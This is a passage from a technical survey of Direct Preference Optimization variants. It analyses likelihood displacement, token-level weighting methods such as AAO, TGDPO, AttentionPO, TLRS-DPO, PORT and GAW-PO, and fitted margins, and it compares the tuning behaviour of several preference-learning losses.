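The RLHF optimum itself lowers the probability of many chosen responses. Under its formula, a response loses probability whenever its reward is below β log Z(x), a kind of average reward under the reference model. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, raters prefer B to C 62% of the time, yet B's optimal probability is 0.41, down from 0.50. A response can win its comparison and still be worse than what the model usually writes. If B is paired only with C, a loss that always raises the chosen response's probability raises B's when it should fall.

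*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. If the chosen responses follow the reference model's distribution, as they roughly do when that model has been fine-tuned on them, any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. But if they are the preferred responses in pairs sampled from the reference model, the bound applies to the chosen and rejected responses together. The average log-probability of the chosen responses can then rise if that of the rejected responses falls by more.

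Whether a fall in the chosen response's probability does damage depends on which responses gain probability instead. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that this displacement is often benign in that setting. In mathematics, only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic.

The quality of the data relative to the model also matters. According to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, so training Llama to make those responses more likely could make it worse. For such data they propose APO-down, with the loss σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l). Its coefficient on the chosen response is zero at the start and becomes negative once |u| exceeds |r_w|, so it makes both responses less likely.

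They trained Llama on UltraFeedback's own pairs and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. On the June 2024 version, the average change in score was +0.6 points with APO-down, −0.7 with DPO and −2.0 with APO-zero. On the August version, the changes were +3.5, +2.9 and +1.3. APO-down did best and APO-zero worst both times, which supports letting the chosen likelihood fall when the model already writes better responses than the chosen ones.

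D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best result, a gain of 7.65 points, by training with an APO loss on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had minimally revised Llama's own response. Razin and colleagues instead recommend pairs with clearly distinct responses. The two recommendations may be compatible, because shared wording does not reliably predict displacement and an APO loss can limit displacement.

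## Weights on individual tokens

DPOP, NCA and similar losses give each response its own coefficient, but all tokens within a response still share it. A rejected response may contain one error among dozens of correct tokens, and penalising them all equally can suppress text that also belongs in a good answer. Several methods therefore give each token its own weight.

### How token weights enter the gradient

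Let δ_t be the log-ratio of token t, given the prompt and the preceding tokens:

δ_t(y) = log[ π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

DPO adds up these log-ratios over the chosen response and subtracts those of the rejected one. With a weight a_t on each chosen token and b_t on each rejected token, the margin becomes

u_tok = β [ Σ_t a_t δ_t(y_w) − Σ_t b_t δ_t(y_l) ]

The loss is −log σ(u_tok). If training treats the weights as constants, its gradient is

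∇ℓ = −β σ(−u_tok) [ Σ_t a_t ∇log π_θ(y_w,t) − Σ_t b_t ∇log π_θ(y_l,t) ]

Each weight multiplies the gradient of its own token and also changes the margin inside the sigmoid, which affects every token in the pair. At the start of training all log-ratios are zero, so only the first effect is present. If every token in both responses has the same weight c, the result is DPO with cβ in place of β.

The pair weight depends on u_tok in the same way that DPO's pair weight depends on the ordinary margin. If the token weights don't depend on which response the rater preferred, the fitted value of u_tok is also the same as DPO's fitted margin, 1.10 for p = 0.75. The ordinary margin can then take many values, because the loss fixes only the weighted sum.

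### An example with one wrong number

Suppose the prompt is "How many eggs are in four boxes of six?" The chosen response is "Four boxes hold 24 eggs" and the rejected one is "4 × 6 = 26". If each symbol and number is one token, the rejected response has four correct tokens and one wrong token.

Suppose the chosen response's gradient has squared length 5, and its inner product is 2 with the gradient of each of the four correct rejected tokens and −1 with that of "26". The inner products sum to 7, so DPO's first step changes the chosen log-probability by 5 − 7 = −2, in units of ηβσ(−u). With weights of 0.27 on the correct tokens and 0.62 on "26", the same step raises the chosen log-probability by 3.5. A uniform weight of 0.34, the average of the five weights, raises it by 2.6 but penalises "26" only about half as much.

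The second effect appears later. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio has risen to 2, while in the rejected response the log-ratio of each correct token has fallen to −4 and that of "26" to −2. With β = 0.1, DPO's margin is 2 and its pair weight is 0.119, although most of the margin comes from lowering the probability of correct tokens. The token-weighted margin is 0.75, which gives a pair weight of 0.32. The coefficient on "26" is 0.32 × 0.62 = 0.20, larger than DPO's 0.119. A token weight below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller penalty than DPO's, contrary to *GAW-PO*'s claim about its own weights.

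### Tokens that both responses share

In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose reducing the weight of tokens that closely match a token in the other response. They argue that DPO raises the probability of such a token in one response and lowers it in the other, so the gradients conflict and largely cancel.

When two responses begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly, so they already have no effect on DPO. Reducing their weight equally in both responses changes nothing. AAO can matter only where the same or a similar word follows different text in the two responses.

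AAO compares the tokens' input embeddings and gives each token a similarity score S between 0 and 1. Two thresholds, a > b, divide the tokens into three groups:

- If S > a, the weight is (1 − S)².
- If S lies between b and a, the weight is 1.
- If S < b, the weight is 1 + S.

A small network sets the thresholds during training. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the weight drops from 1 to 0.16 at the upper threshold and reaches 0 for an exact match. The rule for the lowest group is odd: a token with no counterpart at all gets weight 1, while one with S = 0.29 gets 1.29. Li and colleagues found little benefit in adjusting the weights of the middle group. (Their printed formula for S always equals 1, so the code presumably normalises the similarities differently.)

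The AAO paper reports gains over DPO of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on Arena-Hard. In *GAW-PO*'s experiments, AAO averaged 40.5% on eleven benchmarks, slightly below DPO's 41.0%, but that version of AAO used fixed thresholds. AAO relies on input embeddings, which ignore context, so it would treat a wrong "6" in the rejected response as shared if the chosen response used "6" correctly elsewhere.

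### Rewards from an earlier DPO model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, take the weights from a token-level reward. Any reward model that scores individual tokens would do, but in practice they first train a model with ordinary DPO and use its implicit reward for each token:

r̂_t = β log[ π_DPO(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

The weights are 1 + αr̂_t for chosen tokens and 1 − αr̂_t for rejected ones. With α = 0.5, a token with a reward of 0.3 gets a weight of 1.15 in a chosen response and 0.85 in a rejected one. A chosen token with a negative reward still has a positive weight, so the loss pushes its probability up, though less strongly. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' claim that such a token would become less likely.

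Their derivation leaves a constant inside the sigmoid for each pair, because the partition functions no longer cancel. They drop it, arguing that the sigmoid is an increasing function, so the constant does not affect which policy is best for a pair. This is true for one pair in isolation, but across a dataset the constant acts like a target margin, so dropping it can change the trained policy.

On AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO's raw win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points above DPO's in four set-ups. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for longer, until the loss converged, TGDPO won 43.9% of comparisons, DPO 30.7% and SimPO 4.6%.

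The quality of the token reward had little effect on TGDPO's score. With rewards from two DPO models whose win rates were 34.8% and 41.7%, TGDPO scored 42.8% and 43.9%. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it may also mean that much of the gain does not depend on identifying the right tokens.

### Attention from a model acting as judge

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the starting model which of the two responses is better. Their method, AttentionPO, records how much attention the one-token verdict pays to each response token in the last layer, averaged over attention heads and both orders of presentation. If A_t is this attention, the weight is

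a_t = |y| A_t / Σ_s A_s

so the weights in each response average 1. The first token attracts attention whatever it says, so its weight is reset to 1.

These weights are very uneven. For the chosen responses of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the reported averages imply a standard deviation of about 4.5 and a largest weight of about 33. The tokens with the most attention include "Yes", "No", "False" and "doesn".

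Huang and colleagues derive the loss from an RLHF objective with a separate KL penalty for each token. The usual closed-form solution is no longer exact, so they bound its distance from the true optimum. For responses of several hundred tokens and weights this uneven, the bound far exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it gives no practical guarantee.

Whether AttentionPO outperforms DPO depends on the model and the benchmark. On the instruct model, AttentionPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (60.8% against 49.0%), but DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (54.0% against 52.1%). On the base model, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (22.9% against 21.6%), and AttentionPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (49.7% against 38.5%).

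Huang and colleagues also had the model divide each response into parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. Only a sixth of the pairs survived filtering, but training on those for up to five passes gave 58.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.4% on Arena-Hard. Weights from sources other than attention can evidently work in this set-up too.

### Extra penalties for risky tokens

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, add a penalty for rejected tokens that have become more likely than under the reference model. Each rejected token gets a risk score, such as r_t = max(0, δ_t). A token is high-risk if its score reaches

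τ = median(r) + κ · median|r_t − median(r)|

where κ sets how strict the test is. If Ω is the set of high-risk tokens, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(u) + (λα_k/|Ω|) Σ_{t∈Ω} r_t

The factor α_k grows during training. The formula reduces the probability of risky tokens more strongly, although Ji and Wan describe the method as down-weighting them. The penalty is outside the sigmoid, so it doesn't fade as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, λα_k = 0.5 and ten high-risk tokens, the penalty adds 0.05 to each token's coefficient. DPO's coefficient is 0.05 at the start and 0.012 at a margin of 2.

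If at least half of the rejected tokens have become less likely, both medians are 0 and so is τ. Every token then counts as high-risk under the version of the score above. Only tokens with a positive score add to the loss, but dividing by |Ω| spreads the penalty over the whole response. A smooth risk function would avoid this.

TLRS-DPO won 73.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 62.8% for DPO. In an ablation on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 72.4% with DPO, 75.1% with TLRS-DPO without token-level scoring, and 80.7% with the full method. About a third of the gain over DPO therefore didn't require token-level scoring.

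A token with a higher probability is not necessarily wrong. In the egg example, training on the chosen response may also make the correct multiplication in the rejected response more likely. TLRS-DPO would then penalise those tokens more, whereas GAW-PO would penalise them less.

### PORT: limiting the effect of wrong labels

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive token weights from the effect of label noise on the gradient. Let η be the probability that a pair's label is reversed. Reversing a label adds u to the DPO loss and therefore βd to its gradient. The average error in the gradient is

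B = β E[ η d ]

Token weights can reduce this error, but they also distort the gradient from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues bound the two effects separately. The bound on the first grows with E[wη‖∇δ_t‖], where δ_t here stands for the log-ratio of the t-th chosen token minus that of the t-th rejected token. The bound on the second grows with the KL divergence between the reweighted and original data, E[w log w]. They then solve

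minimise over w: E[ wη‖∇δ_t‖ ] + (1/λ) E[ w log w ], with E[w] = 1

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier μ for the constraint, gives

η‖∇δ_t‖ + (1/λ)(log w + 1) + μ = 0

w ∝ exp( −λη‖∇δ_t‖ )

Positions with a high noise rate and a large gradient should therefore get little weight.

For a small λ, they also derive a sufficient condition for the weights to reduce the total error. If labels are flipped at random at rate ε, the condition is that ε exceeds the average of σ(−u) over correctly labelled pairs. That average is 1/2 at the start of training, so the condition fails for any noise rate below 1/2. At 30% noise, it holds once a typical margin exceeds 0.85. Zhu and colleagues say the condition can hold early in training when noise is concentrated on close pairs. In arguing this, they replace the true reward difference with the policy's own margin, which is still zero at the start.

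Since η is unknown and token gradients are expensive, PORT uses a proxy. It ranks all token probabilities in a batch from 0 to 1. If F_w,t and F_l,t are the ranks of the t-th chosen and rejected tokens, both get the weight

w_t = γ exp( −ρ_c (F_l,t − F_w,t) )

with γ = 1.5 and ρ_c = 0.3. The rank gap has a correlation of 0.45 with the noise-weighted gradient size, so it explains about a fifth of the variance. Pairing tokens by position is also arbitrary once the responses diverge.

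The weights range only from 1.11 to 2.02 and are largest where the policy already favours the chosen token. When the ranks are equal, PORT is the same as DPO with β = 0.15. In that case, with margins measured as in DPO at β = 0.1, the combined weights at the four test margins are 1.50, 0.75, 0.07 and 0.0002, and the fitted margin for p = 0.75 is 0.73.

With 30% of the AlpacaFarm labels flipped, Llama 2 7B beat its starting version in 67.6% of decided comparisons after training with PORT, 62.1% with robust DPO and 56.8% with DPO. On Qwen3 4B, PORT scored 53.6%, about the same as a method that selects which pairs to train on (53.8%).

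The safety results are less convincing. After training on Anthropic's data with 30% of the labels flipped, a classifier rated 55% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 42% of DPO's, but the test had only 100 prompts. Zhu and colleagues print only one example of a harmless response, and it answers a question about pushing a sister into a river with a long, irrelevant story about Mother's Day.

### GAW-PO: agreement between gradients

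GAW-PO uses the inner products from the example directly. Let g_t be the log-probability gradient of rejected token t, with v_w again for the chosen response's gradient. With weights b_t on the rejected tokens, a small step changes the chosen log-probability by approximately

ηβσ(−u_tok) ( ‖v_w‖² − Σ_t b_t g_t·v_w )

Penalising a token with a positive inner product therefore contributes to likelihood displacement, while penalising one with a negative inner product counteracts it.

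*GAW-PO* changes v_w before comparing the gradients. A token with probability q contributes a logit gradient of size 2(1 − q), so tokens that the model already predicts confidently would hardly count. The method divides each chosen token's gradient by this size and adds up the results to get g_pair. It also averages these directions over the whole dataset to get g_global. The score and weight of a rejected token are

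s_t = max( g_t·g_pair, g_t·g_global )

b_t = σ( −s_t / max_k |s_k| )

where k runs over the tokens of the same response. Taking the larger inner product protects a token if it helps either its own pair's chosen response or chosen responses in general. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

With g_pair equal to v_w and no global direction, the formula gives the weights used in the egg example, 0.27 and 0.62. All weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most harmful token loses at least a quarter of its direct weight. One extreme score can also push all the other weights towards 0.5.

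Computing full gradients for every token would take too much compute, so the method measures gradients only in a small set of added parameters and fixes the weights before training. This took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run. The weights depend on context. A marker that opens a code block got a high weight when the prompt included an instruction to return only a JSON array, and a low weight when it didn't.

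At β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% on the eleven benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.0%, but GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. The sweep over β is a fairer test because both methods used the same learning rate. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO did best.

### What the control experiment shows

GAW-PO both reduces and redistributes the total penalty on rejected responses. To separate the two effects, *GAW-PO* reports two controls at β = 0.002. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the gradient-based weights. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table gives average scores in per cent over three runs.

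| Benchmarks | Gradient-based | Uniform | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning (2) | 66.6 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Coding (3) | 54.8 | 48.8 | 44.7 |
| Question answering (2) | 52.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| All 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

The uniform weight recovered most of what DPO had lost. The gradient-based weights scored 2.09 points higher than the uniform weight and 3.36 points higher than the random weights.

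The success of the uniform weight is easy to explain. With a weight c on every rejected token, the margin becomes

u_tok = cβρ + (1 − c) r_w

where r_w is again the implicit reward of the chosen response. At c = 0.489, about half of DPO's margin remains, and the other term rewards making the chosen response more likely. The ratio of the chosen to the rejected coefficient is 2.04, similar to DPOP's ratio of 2 when λ = 1, but it applies throughout training. If raters disagree, this loss has no finite fitted margin for two responses in isolation, because raising both implicit rewards lowers the loss for either label.

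The extra 2.09 points come mainly from HumanEval+, a coding test on which gradient-based weights scored 75.4%, uniform weights 62.4% and random weights 53.9%. Without this test, the lead over uniform weights shrinks to 1.0 point. A variant of GAW-PO that replaced the global direction with two cluster averages scored 63.0% on HumanEval+ and led uniform weights by only 0.9 points overall. Choosing the right tokens seems to help, but how much is uncertain.

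The random control is also flawed because its weights vary more than GAW-PO's, and its lower score may partly reflect extreme values. Shuffling the gradient-based weights among the tokens of each response would preserve their distribution and change only which token gets which weight.

The other methods' gains over DPO are therefore weak evidence that they identify the right tokens. PORT lacks a simple control, such as a constant weight of 1.5 or DPO with β = 0.15. Zhu and colleagues tested three values each of γ and ρ_c, but did not test ρ_c = 0. At ρ_c = 0.3, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the validation margin from 0.09 to 0.31. At γ = 1.5, the margin stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 as ρ_c changed, so the overall scale affected the margin far more than the differences between tokens did.

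AttentionPO's weights average 1, so a control with uniform weights is DPO with the same β and learning rate. Its DPO baseline instead used the settings from Meng and colleagues' SimPO experiments. A control for TGDPO could shuffle the token rewards within each response, and a control for TLRS-DPO could apply the same total penalty to randomly chosen tokens. AAO needs a control with the same average weight on each response, since a different average changes the effective β or the balance between the two responses.

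## What the weighting schemes share and where they differ

Most of the schemes so far keep the structure of DPO's gradient but change its coefficients. They change the shape of the pair weight g(u), an outside multiplier, β, or the balance between the two responses. The table compares them, using constants from the earlier sections.

Each method calculates the margin from its own score. For example, DPO sums log-ratios to a reference model, while SimPO averages log-probabilities per token. A margin of 2 therefore corresponds to different policies in different rows, and the table compares how each method's weight changes with the margin, not training runs. The overall size of the weights in a row again means little.

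| Scheme | Weight | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Fitted margin, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−u) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| IPO | 2(1 − u) | 10 | 2 | −2 | −10 | 0.50 |
| SLiC (log-ratio version) | 1 if u < 1, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| SimPO, ODPO (m = 1) | σ(m − u) | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 1.78 |
| GapPO (gap 3.6) | gap × σ(−u) | 3.54 | 1.80 | 0.429 | 0.009 | 1.10 |
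| SP²DPO (β = 0.3) | 3σ(−3u) | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.007 | 0.00000005 | 0.37 |
| Conservative DPO (ε = 0.1) | σ(−u) − ε | 0.882 | 0.400 | 0.019 | −0.098 | 0.85 |
| Robust DPO (ε = 0.1) | σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.244 | 0.127 | 1.47 |
| ROPO (α = 3) | 0.75σ(−u)(1 + 3σ(u)) | 0.776 | 0.938 | 0.326 | 0.007 | 2.12 |
| Fixed multiplier σ(u) | σ(u)σ(−u) | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.002 | none |
| FocalPO (γ = 0.05) | σ(u)^γ σ(−u)(1 + γ log σ(u)) | 0.642 | 0.466 | 0.118 | 0.002 | 1.22 |
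| Uni-DPO (γ = 3, τ = 0.8) | σ(τ−u)^γ [σ(−u) − γσ(u−τ) log σ(u)] | 1.054 | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.000000002 | 0.47 |
| WPO (multiplier 0.81) | 0.81σ(−u) | 0.795 | 0.405 | 0.097 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| PORT (equal ranks) | 1.5σ(−1.5u) | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.0002 | 0.73 |
| DPOP (λ = 1) | separate | 2.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.002, 0.002 | 1.10 |
| Cal-DPO (β = 0.1) | separate | 51, 51 | 10.5, 10.5 | −10, −10 | −50, −50 | 0.48 |
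| NCA | separate | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.10, 0.13 | −0.43, 0.02 | 1.10 |
| APO-zero | separate | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.05 | none |

For SP²DPO and PORT, u is the margin that DPO would compute at β = 0.1. The last four rows give the coefficients of the chosen and the rejected response, assuming the margin is split equally between their implicit rewards. Uni-DPO's row leaves out its quality factor. The table omits HyPO, AMaPO and ξ-DPO, whose weights depend on more than the margin.

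### Which weights change the optimum

Some of these weights change what the policy learns, and others change only how fast it learns it. To tell them apart, suppose that pair k has n_k labels, of which a share p_k favours response A, and that a scheme gives the pair an outside multiplier w_k > 0. The total expected loss is

Σ_k n_k w_k [ p_k f(u_k) + (1 − p_k) f(−u_k) ]

Each bracket is smallest at that pair's fitted margin, whatever the value of w_k. If the policy can reach all the fitted margins at once, every term is at its minimum, so changing the w_k doesn't change the optimum. This is why GapPO and WPO have the same fitted margin as DPO.

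The proof requires the multiplier to be the same whichever response won. The fixed multiplier σ(u) fails this condition because reversing a label changes the sign of u.

The same reasoning shows which changes to the shape of g(u) are harmless. Any weight can be written as g(u) = s(u)σ(−u), where s(u) is its ratio to DPO's weight. The net push on the margin is then

p s(u) σ(−u) − (1 − p) s(−u) σ(u)

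If s(u) = s(−u), then s(u) factors out, and the push is zero exactly where DPO's is. Conversely, if the fitted margin equals DPO's for every p, then s must be symmetric. The Savage loss has a symmetric s(u) = 2σ(u)σ(−u), so it fitted a margin of 1.10 despite its very different shape. A weight can therefore fall at both extremes, as several schemes for hard or noisy pairs are designed to ensure, without distorting the fitted preference.

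Few of the published shapes are symmetric in this sense. Target margins, robust DPO, ROPO and FocalPO all give labels that agree with the majority relatively more weight than DPO does, so they fit a larger margin. IPO, conservative DPO and Uni-DPO do the opposite. SP²DPO and PORT keep the sigmoid but change β, which changes the fitted log-ratio difference.

A policy can't always reach every fitted margin at once, even if it can set each response's probability freely. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 90% prefer A to C. DPO's fitted margins are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20, which are consistent because the first two add up to the third. IPO's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which no policy can satisfy because the first two add up to 1.0. IPO's optimum on these three comparisons therefore depends on their multipliers. This conflict doesn't arise when each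 prompt has only one pair.

With a single label per pair, DPO has no finite optimum, so a multiplier's effect on speed also affects the final policy.

### When the model cannot fit every pair

Under DPO, fitting one pair can also worsen the fit to another if the policy class is too restricted to fit them all. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt, three responses and one parameter. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference model, with θ = 0, gives them equal probabilities. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely.

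With β = 1, the margin of A over B is 2θ, that of A over C is θ and that of B over C is −θ. The true reward differences are −1, 1 and 2. The comparisons of A with B are therefore best fitted by θ = −0.5, those of B with C by θ = −2, and those of A with C by θ = 1. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives the compromise:

2n_AB [σ(−1) − σ(2θ)] + n_AC [σ(1) − σ(θ)] − n_BC [σ(2) − σ(−θ)] = 0

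The counts n determine which comparisons have the most influence. The table shows the results for two sets of counts when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| Method | Comparisons A–B, B–C, A–C | θ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| IPO and DPOP | 5, 5, 50 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
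| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | either | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

When comparisons of A with C dominate, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below the reference model's. IPO and DPOP fail in the same way, but to a lesser degree. When the counts are balanced, DPO ranks B first. It still ranks C above A, but this policy class allows no other order when B comes first.

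Counts and multipliers enter the loss only as the product n_k w_k, so a multiplier can cause or correct the same reversal as the counts. By the equation above, θ is positive when comparisons of A with C have more than 3.65 times the weight of each of the others. With balanced counts, a multiplier of 4 on those comparisons would be enough. If there are instead 20 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair, DPO settles at θ = 0.04, slightly favouring A. Multiplying each loss by the true reward gap, as GapPO would, doubles the weight of the comparisons of B with C and moves θ to −0.12, which favours B. For a restricted model, any choice of multipliers affects the fitted result, as does the choice of which pairs to collect.

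Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response, so that the loss becomes

−log σ( u + δ_w − δ_l )

The offsets δ account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. AuxDPO requires the average of δ∇log π_ref over responses from the reference model to be zero, so that the offsets do not also absorb the part the policy can represent. Close to the reference model, adding offsets that meet this condition to the reward would not change the best policy under the RLHF objective.

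In the example, this condition means that A and B must have the same offset. The true rewards 1, 2 and 0 are then the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can represent with θ = −0.5, and the offsets 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Every comparison fits exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result. The answer is still an approximation, accurate only for large β. Maximising the exact RLHF objective at β = 1 gives θ ≈ −1 and an average reward of 1.42.

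The offsets give each pair a learned target margin, m = δ_l − δ_w, in the sense used for SimPO and ODPO. Unlike SimPO's constant margin, this one changes sign when the label is reversed, so it does not exaggerate the majority preference on every pair.

AuxDPO improved results in language models too. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten possible answers each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

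The theory does not readily explain these gains. It assumes more possible responses than parameters, but the model has 8 billion parameters and a dataset has at most a few hundred thousand pairs. The gradients of the recorded responses are therefore probably linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets meet the condition exactly and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The code instead enforces the condition loosely within each batch and adds a small reward for large offsets, up to a cap of 1. The improvement may therefore come from the extra freedom in the margins rather than from the theory's correction.

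### Comparisons with equal tuning

Each scheme beat DPO in at least some experiments in its own paper, but the comparison also depends on how well the DPO baseline was tuned. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning can matter by training Qwen3 models of five sizes with ordinary DPO over a grid of learning rates and β values. They rated the resulting models on the Elo scale, which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units.

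For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, which means the better model would win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved the fine-tuned starting model by 176 points, and the worst settings made it worse. Good settings did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or datasets, so a new loss can look better than it is if the baseline uses settings tuned for a different model or dataset.

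Validation loss did not identify the good settings either. Its rank correlation with benchmark results was between 0.10 and 0.18 across all model sizes, and for the smallest model, selecting by it gave the worst setting for chat. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for benchmarks with fixed answers.

Tang and colleagues compared the six losses of the GPO family across two learning rates and values of β from 0.01 to 100. They trained summarisation models for 20,000 steps, then used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, treated as ground truth, to compare each checkpoint with a fixed opponent.

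For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The six curves of win rate against KL divergence had similar shapes and peaked at similar heights and divergences. The peak occurred at a β of about 1 for the two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. The expansion around u = 0 predicts only a twofold difference in β between the logistic and squared losses.

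In a second test, a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries. All the losses again had similar peaks, with β between 0.1 and 1. In both tests, the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. However, all six losses use the same margin and the same direction d, and summarisation may be too easy to show differences between them.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of losses, eight in all, on several tasks. Four are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO), meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise (APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) and push each score towards its own target.

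ORPO and ASFT both use the log-odds of a response, log[π/(1 − π)], where π is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. ORPO applies DPO's logistic loss to the difference between the log-odds of the two responses in a pair, and ASFT applies a logistic loss to each response's log-odds separately. The original versions of both methods train on their preference loss and the fine-tuning loss at the same time and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved fine-tuning into a separate first stage and added a β, so that all eight methods followed the same procedure.

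Adding a separate first stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 percentage points. At β = 1, ASFT's push on the chosen response is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, while its push on the rejected response weakens as that response becomes unlikely. A small β keeps the two pushes closer to equal.

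Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The table gives the best results for summaries by Llama 3.2 3B and for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, with the settings chosen for the 8B model.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) | β, 8B | Learning rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 0.003 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ |
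| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 0.001 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 0.003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of one another. Each figure is based on 500 summaries and has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these seven are indistinguishable. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback did not clearly separate the losses either.

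At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO and SimPO had length-controlled win rates of 28.2% and 27.7%, while NCA and Cal-DPO both had 23.2%. If the type of loss had no effect on the scores, such a complete separation would occur by chance one time in 70. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B. On mathematics problems, with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the pairwise losses did at least as well as the pointwise ones.

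More thorough tuning doesn't explain the pairwise lead, since at 8 billion parameters NCA was tuned over 36 combinations of β and learning rate and SimPO over only seven. However, APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate tested, and DPO and IPO at the highest, so better settings may lie outside the range. The losses also differ in length normalisation, which SimPO, ORPO and ASFT use and the other five do not. Comparing ORPO with ASFT avoids that problem because they share the same score and normalisation, and ORPO, the pairwise loss, leads by 7.4 points.

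Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to a prompt-specific bias, the average score of a prompt's responses. A pairwise loss does not depend on this average, because changing both scores by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. A pointwise loss also trains the model to correct the average, which takes up capacity the model could have used to rank difficult pairs. An easy task leaves enough capacity for both, and a very hard one leaves too little for the difficult pairs under either loss, so the gap should appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

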